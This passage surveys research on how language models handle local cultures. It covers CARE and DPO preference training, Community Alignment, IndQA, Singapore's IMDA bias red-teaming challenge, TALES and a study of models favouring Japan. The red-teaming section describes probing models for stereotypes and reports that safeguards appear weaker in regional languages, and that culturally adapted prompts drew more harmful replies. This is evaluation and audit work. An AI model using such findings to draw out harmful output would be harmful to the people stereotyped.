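Salamanca and colleagues also ran two tests of culture. NormAd describes everyday situations in 75 countries and asks whether someone's behaviour is acceptable there. When tested in the local languages, at least one version of Tiny Aya beat Gemma in 39 countries. This overstates Tiny Aya's advantage, because it had four versions and Gemma had only one. If all five models were equally good and their errors unrelated, a version of Tiny Aya would come first in about 60 countries. The four versions are closely related, so the expected number is lower, but still more than half of the countries. On BLEnD's questions about everyday life, a version of Tiny Aya led in 8 of 16 countries and regions.

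The models generally did better in English than in the local language on both tests. The drop on NormAd was largest for African countries. Weak proficiency in the local languages is a likely reason, although a Cohere model translated the NormAd stories from English, which may have made them harder. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya's language ability was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most resources. That seems to contradict Cohere's claim of balance, but the study includes languages such as Abkhaz that are not among Tiny Aya's 70.

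### CARE: native speakers rate the answers

CARE tests native judgement more directly. Guo and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Sony, collected 3,490 questions in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Some came from Aya and other datasets. International students wrote others after reading online posts about culture shock, which often describe things that locals take for granted. Nine models answered the questions, and people wrote some answers too. Native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 10, for a total of about 31,700 rated answers.

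The team then trained four open-weight models, mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each question, DPO takes the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers and adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(*β* × (gain of the better answer − gain of the worse answer))

The gain of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. σ is the same S-shaped function as in the item response model. The constant *β*, often about 0.1, controls how far the trained model can move from the original model.

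For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained the same models on general preference data about qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 150 separate questions per language, and its grades correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' grades. Each cell below gives the score before training, after training on the best of the general datasets, and after training on CARE.

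| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 / 5.77 / 5.85 | 6.49 / 6.38 / 6.90 | 5.09 / 5.06 / 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 / 4.88 / 5.06 | 7.29 / 7.55 / 7.61 | 3.78 / 3.80 / 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 / 3.88 / 3.87 | 3.78 / 4.16 / 4.89 | 2.63 / 2.67 / 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 / 2.22 / 2.39 | 3.53 / 3.69 / 3.61 | 2.34 / 2.22 / 2.35 |

CARE did better in 10 of the 12 cases. It raised scores by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 0.16 for the best general data. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance.

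Guo and colleagues say that CARE achieved this with 3 to 17 times fewer examples. The dataset sizes they list support that claim for Arabic. In Japanese, one general dataset was about 17 times as large as CARE's training set, but the other was smaller. In Chinese, CARE's training set was nearly as large as two of the general datasets and larger than the third.

The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions, which favours CARE. Scores still rose for most models and languages on BLEnD and the original INCLUDE, which CARE did not draw on for training, but they did not rise on the Arabic part of INCLUDE.

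### Whether the training adds facts or changes tone

DPO only makes one existing answer more likely than another. If neither contains the right fact, the model can't learn it from the comparison and may only learn a more suitable tone. CARE's results by category give some support to this. Averaged over the four models and three languages, the gain was 0.58 points on everyday commonsense, 0.51 on opinions and 0.38 on social norms. The gain was only 0.29 on questions about particular cultural items and 0.17 on proverbs, slang and other points of language, two categories where a correct answer depends mostly on having the relevant knowledge. Mistral, which had little knowledge to begin with, got worse on Chinese cultural items.

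Training on more Japanese text helped Llama 3.1 8B far more than CARE did. The original model scored 2.63 on the Japanese questions, and CARE raised this to 3.11. Swallow, a version with continued pretraining and example answers in Japanese, scored 5.69. Adding CARE raised Swallow's score to 6.01, slightly above the 5.82 of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Preference training seems most useful once a model has learned about the place.

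Training on CARE's example answers did not do better, although example answers can in principle teach a model new facts. It barely changed Llama's scores and lowered Gemma's Japanese score from 5.09 to 3.49.

Sahu and colleagues also gained little from training Tiny Aya further on 474,800 examples tagged as cultural. Its NormAd score rose by 0.2 points and its BLEnD score fell by 0.8. The examples were English prompts translated into 66 other languages, so there were probably only about 7,000 different ones, with little in them that a local person would have written. In a second experiment, the team trained the base model on the full dataset with tags for culture, place and subject. It scored 8 points higher on NormAd than with the same training without tags, but 1 point lower on BLEnD. The tags apparently helped the model judge behaviour without teaching it more about daily life.

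### Community Alignment: the answers people choose from

Collecting varied preferences requires varied answers as well as varied people. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four replies to each. The team had edited three replies to express different values, such as traditional, secular or a balance of the two. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

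Preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 models tested varied little. Nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may overstate how many people the models fail to serve.

Developers usually collect candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times. If each answer has a probability *p* of expressing traditional values, the chance of getting at least one such answer in a set of four is

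1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, 15% of such sets contained a traditional answer, which corresponds to a *p* of about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need 23 answers per question to have a 60% chance of including one, which is more than anyone will read and compare. In the other 85% of sets, annotators could not express a preference for a traditional answer, no matter how many took part.

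To solve this, the team asked one model for four answers at once and told it that the answers should represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and the share with an answer stressing economic and physical security from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

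They then tested whether models could learn from the more varied sets. GPT-4o simulated annotators with particular values, and the team trained two Llama models on its choices. With ordinary sets, the trained models expressed the intended values better than the originals only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With varied sets, they did so about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows that the models can learn such preferences, but not that real users would be happier.

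The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Its main limitation for local knowledge is that it records which answer people liked, which may not be the accurate one. An Italian who prefers a warm reply about school holidays may not have checked the dates. What counts as diverse also depends on the model, and the answer it generates as traditionally Indian could be a stereotype.

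### IndQA: experts write the grading criteria

For factual questions, a developer may need specialists as well as native speakers. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test written by 261 Indian experts, including a Kannada linguist, a Tamil poet and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. Its 2,278 questions are in 12 languages and cover ten subjects, including food, religion and law.

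For each question, the experts also wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. If an answer about a temple meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points but misses one worth 3, it scores 7 out of 10. A language model checks each answer against the criteria. Unlike exact matching, this scoring gives credit for partial knowledge, and it lets a specialist decide which omissions matter.

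OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) had failed, and it warns that the test may put its models at a disadvantage. Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival each answer 60 of 100 draft questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If OpenAI keeps the 40 questions its model failed, that model scores zero on them, while the rival should get about 24 right, or 60%. Newer OpenAI models would score above zero, but they probably share some of the older models' gaps.

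OpenAI plans to use IndQA to measure progress within a family of models instead. The selection affects that too, because it lowers the older models' scores, which makes any later improvement look larger.

### Who speaks for a country

One annotator can't represent a nation, but many of these datasets come close to relying on one. Two people rated most of CARE's Arabic answers, although Arabic speakers live in more than 20 countries. A third person rated 75 of the questions and agreed closely with them (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1). This shows that the ratings are repeatable, but not that a Moroccan and an Iraqi would agree.

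Some questions need more annotators than others. One well-informed Malaysian can explain what nasi lemak is, but even factual questions can require more than a native speaker's knowledge. CARE's Japanese annotators could answer 93% of the commonsense questions without looking anything up, but only 17% of those about particular cultural items. For such items, a source or an expert helps more than extra annotators. Questions about manners or religion need many people, because people disagree about them and the answer should reflect that.

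Standard preference training removes that disagreement. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer reply A and 30% prefer reply B, and the original model was equally likely to give either. The DPO loss is lowest when

probability of A / probability of B = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/*β*)

With *β* at 0.1, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, so a model trained to that point would almost never give the reply that 30% of people wanted. Real training usually stops well before then, but it still shifts the model toward the majority's reply. Recruiting more people would not change the result if they were split the same way.

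A developer can avoid this only by keeping the individual choices. Community Alignment keeps them, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore see how opinion divides and train models that adapt to the user or offer both replies. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices, which can help separate a difference in values from a factual correction.

Pay and credit are unequal as well. Meta's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour for the same work, depending on their country and education. Aya's volunteers were unpaid, but received points and a place on the leaderboard. Unpaid work also limits who takes part. More than two-thirds of Aya's registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. Singh and colleagues suggest that the cost of people's time may partly explain why some regions contributed so little. They released the data under a licence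 that lets anyone use it, including commercially, so Sindhi speakers with enough computing power can build on the one volunteer's work.

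## Singapore's red teaming challenge: auditing models for cultural bias in Asia

In a 2024 test, a language model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. A local reader saw racial stereotypes in these choices. A test of facts would have missed them, because nothing in the conversation is false and choosing the names took some knowledge of Singapore.

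A bias audit is a structured search for output like this. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran one called the AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for failures. Most earlier exercises had looked for biases that matter in North America and Western Europe. *Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge's main aim as a baseline for how AI performs in other languages and cultures.

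### Participants, categories and models

According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology tested models in Singapore in November 2024. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. In December, another 308 people from seven countries took part online. Participants tested the models in English and in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese, and the online round added Tamil.

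The experts first took the categories of an American test and discussed which biases mattered most in their own countries. The organisers settled on four shared categories: gender, geography or national identity, race or religion, and social class. A fifth category covered local concerns, such as caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea. The Vietnamese experts added age, because prejudice in Vietnam tends to be against young people.

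Three of the four models were open-weight: SEA-LION v3 9B, Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The fourth, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, was closed. Each country tested three of the four models under code names.

### How a local judgement became a finding

The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users would, without tricks meant to break the model. Participants flagged replies they thought were biased and explained why. If an annotator agreed that a flagged reply was harmful, it counted as a "successful exploit". Each country had its own annotator for the regional language, while IMDA-affiliated staff judged the English replies. Annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flagged replies in the first round and 1,887 of 3,104 online, about 60% each time.

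Some of the accepted cases are clear, such as a Hindi reply that suggested jobs like sewer cleaner and garbage collector for a man described only as dirty. Others are debatable. One participant objected that a Hindi list of visionary social reformers contained only Hindu-sounding names, but one of the four was B. R. Ambedkar, who left Hinduism for Buddhism. IMDA itself doubts a complaint that a model suggested only cities in Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner, since many people there do look for one from their own region.

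A few findings are partly factual errors. In one, a Thai reply accepted a false, insulting explanation of an idiom about older women. People often use the idiom for someone whom experience has made clever, and a model that knew it might have corrected the mistake. It is not clear that more knowledge would have changed the prisoners' names.

### Results by language and type of bias

| Type of bias | Flagged, English | Accepted, English (%) | Flagged, regional | Accepted, regional (%) |
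|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 218 | 47.2 | 352 | 69.6 |
| Geography or national identity | 180 | 48.9 | 330 | 64.8 |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 207 | 55.6 | 298 | 63.8 |
| Social class | 145 | 46.2 | 281 | 66.2 |
| Local concerns | 79 | 44.3 | 119 | 77.3 |
| All | 829 | 49.2 | 1,380 | 67.2 |

These "success rates" measure how often an annotator agreed with a participant, not how often a model gave a biased reply. IMDA does not report the total number of prompts, including those that produced nothing worth flagging, so the rate of biased replies can't be calculated.

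The category shares of accepted replies mostly reflect where participants looked, although IMDA suggests that such figures could help developers decide which safeguards to strengthen. Gender had the largest share of accepted replies, at 26.1%, but it also made up 25.8% of flagged replies, and the two shares are within about half a percentage point of each other for every category. The scoring influenced the finding that 86.1% of accepted cases took a single prompt, since participants earned three points for a one-prompt case and only one for a three-prompt case.

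IMDA cautiously takes the higher acceptance rate in regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. That is plausible, but different people judged the two sets, and the regional annotators may have been less strict. Participants could also reuse their English prompts in the second test after seeing which ones worked.

The differences between languages fit IMDA's explanation better. IMDA found that models did clearly worse in every regional language than in English, except for Mandarin and Hindi. According to the organisers' list, those were the only regional languages that three of the four models supported, so every model tested in them could have been one that supported the language. Only SEA-LION supported Malay, so at least two of the three models tested in Malay did not. Weak command of a language, or too little safety training in it, may therefore explain much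 of the difference. However, IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025) mentions that participants from some countries found it easier to get harmful replies in English.

The challenge cannot show whether open models are more biased than closed ones. IMDA says the models can't be compared directly because participants gave them different prompts, and it publishes no score for any model. A comparison would have been unfair anyway, because the version of SEA-LION that IMDA lists is the base model, which had not been through post-training.

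### TALES: stories that get India wrong

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared open and closed models more systematically, using stories set in India. It also checked whether the models knew the facts they got wrong in their stories.

The team asked 24 people at an Indian academic institution, nine in small groups and 15 individually, to read stories that GPT-4 had set in their home regions and mark whatever seemed wrong. It sorted their comments into seven categories of error: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, language errors and logical errors. In one story, an aunt was called "Phuphaji", which means the husband of a father's sister. In another, the heroine went to a temple to meet a priest named Father Thomas. The clichés were often accurate, like the filter coffee in a South Indian household, but together they gave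 an outsider's picture, and one reader remarked, "I would say the writer is not from India."

Next, 108 native speakers from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five new stories, in English or one of 13 Indian languages. They found at least one error in 88% of the 540 stories, and 5.4 errors per story on average. The 88% includes grammar and spelling errors, which were the most common problem outside English, so it is not a rate of cultural bias. The English stories averaged 0.8 cultural inaccuracies each. Only one person read each story, so it is unclear how many of the errors a second reader would have marked.

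GPT-4.1 turned the marked passages into questions to test the models' knowledge, and people checked the questions. One question is which of three Odia dishes is not usually served at weddings. The table gives the main results. "Cultural details" are words for local food, clothing, customs and the like.

| Model | Errors per story | Cultural details per story | Details misrepresented (%) | Relatability (1–5) | Questions right, English (%) | Questions right, Indian languages (%) |
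|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 86.3 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 79.4 | 62.1 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 82.2 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 72.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 72.2 | 57.6 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 69.4 | 41.0 |

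On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly. Guessing does not explain this score, because even if all 245 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions among the 568 had only two options, the chance-corrected score would still be about 70%. The models also scored 76% on questions drawn from their own English stories. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the models often have the knowledge but fail to apply it when writing.

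That conclusion is convincing for English, although asking which dish does not belong at a wedding gives the model a hint that one of them is out of place, which a request for a story does not. In the Indian languages, the average score was only 60%, so missing facts or weak language skills may explain many more of the errors than in English, especially for Aya.

The closed models did better as a group, but mostly because of Gemini. GPT-4.1 made more errors per story than Llama or Gemma, and readers found its stories slightly less relatable. Llama made the fewest errors, partly because it included the fewest cultural details. A developer who only counted errors could therefore favor a model for including fewer details about Indian culture. The same problem affects comparisons between languages. There were 0.8 cultural inaccuracies per story in English and 0.4 in languages such as Odia and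 Sindhi, but the stories in those languages also had fewer details to get wrong.

### Why models favour Japan

A model can also show bias by leaving places out, even when nothing it writes is offensive. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) asked eight models 1,320 open questions, such as what traditional dances exist, in each of 24 languages. The models had to choose a place, and GPT-4o mini recorded which countries they mentioned.

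Most replies were about a country where the question's language is official. Among other countries, Japan appeared most often in replies from five models and the United States in replies from two, while the two countries appeared equally often in replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lean towards Japan was strongest in languages with plenty of training text. Japan appeared in 27% of replies to English questions, compared with 19% for the United States, but in fewer than 1% of replies in Hindi.

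To find out where this comes from, the team compared eight open-weight models before and after post-training, in English only. When unanswered questions are excluded, the share of replies that mentioned Japan rose from about 14% to 26%. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also report an increase for the United States, but when unanswered questions are excluded, the average share fell from 28% to 26%.

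They could examine OLMo more closely by comparing versions from several stages of its training. The table gives the percentage of answered questions that mentioned each country, calculated from the published counts. The middle stage is the model after training on example answers, and the final stage adds the rest of post-training.

| Model | Japan: base → example answers → final | United States: base → example answers → final |
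|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5 → 32 → 37 | 26 → 17 → 13 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 5 → 37 → 34 | 26 → 17 → 26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 → 12 → 13 | 8 → 49 → 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 → 28 → 17 | 19 → 30 → 29 |

In all four, Japan's share rose most when the model learned from example answers. The team gave the base models a differently worded prompt with sample answers, which could have affected the comparison, but the finished OLMo models still leaned towards Japan and the United States when given the same prompt. The study does not identify which examples were responsible. A researcher could count how often OLMo's public example answers mention Japan, then remove some of those answers and retrain the model.

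This repair would take far fewer resources than pretraining on new text, but it would correct only what the model tends to mention. A model that mentions Malian dances more often also needs to have learned facts about them.

### From a finding to a fix

None of these audits estimates how often people meet such output in ordinary use. That depends on two numbers for each kind of request:

share of conversations affected = sum over kinds of request of (how common the request is × how often the reply is biased)

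If one conversation in 10,000 asks for a story with characters from several ethnic groups, and half of those stories contain a stereotype, the problem affects one conversation in 20,000. TALES roughly estimates how often stories contain stereotypes for one kind of request. Data on how often people make such requests has to come from records of real use, which chatbot companies hold.

Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* describes the audit's results as a call for developers to fix their models, but none of the four developers appears to have announced a change in response. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA staff say that models are still often less safe outside English, and advise developers to tune and safeguard their applications for each language.

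Most of the follow-up work has been more testing. IMDA planned to build automatic tests from the results, and *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a separate safety test for Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* found that prompts adapted to local culture drew more harmful replies from four small open models than direct translations did. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) brought together more than 80 people from 14 countries, but it tested whether applications leak data, so it can't show whether the stereotypes have become less common.

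Before trying to fix a bias, a developer would have to check that it is real. A model that gave the three prisoners one Chinese, one Indian and one Malay name at random would produce the same pairing one time in six, so a single conversation is weak evidence. IMDA also notes that models sometimes gave both harmless and harmful replies to an identical prompt. Running the request 100 times would show whether the stereotyped pairing appears much more often than the roughly 17 times expected by chance. For questions that make a model choose between two groups, IMDA suggests reversing the order of the groups, since a model may pick whichever comes first.

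The right fix depends on the cause. Correcting the Thai idiom requires a source with the right meaning, in the training text or through retrieval. Correcting the prisoners' names requires example answers or preference comparisons in which the crime does not predict the prisoner's ethnic group. The flagged replies come with reasons for rejecting them but no better versions, which local people would still have to write. After the fix, the developer should test the model on new situations and check that it has not simply stopped using Malay names.

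Only Anthropic can retrain Claude, but a university or ministry with enough computing power could retrain SEA-LION, Aya or Llama, if the licence allows it. But the fix would reach only people who use the retrained version. Everyone else's model would keep the stereotypes until the original developer adopted the change and users downloaded the new weights.
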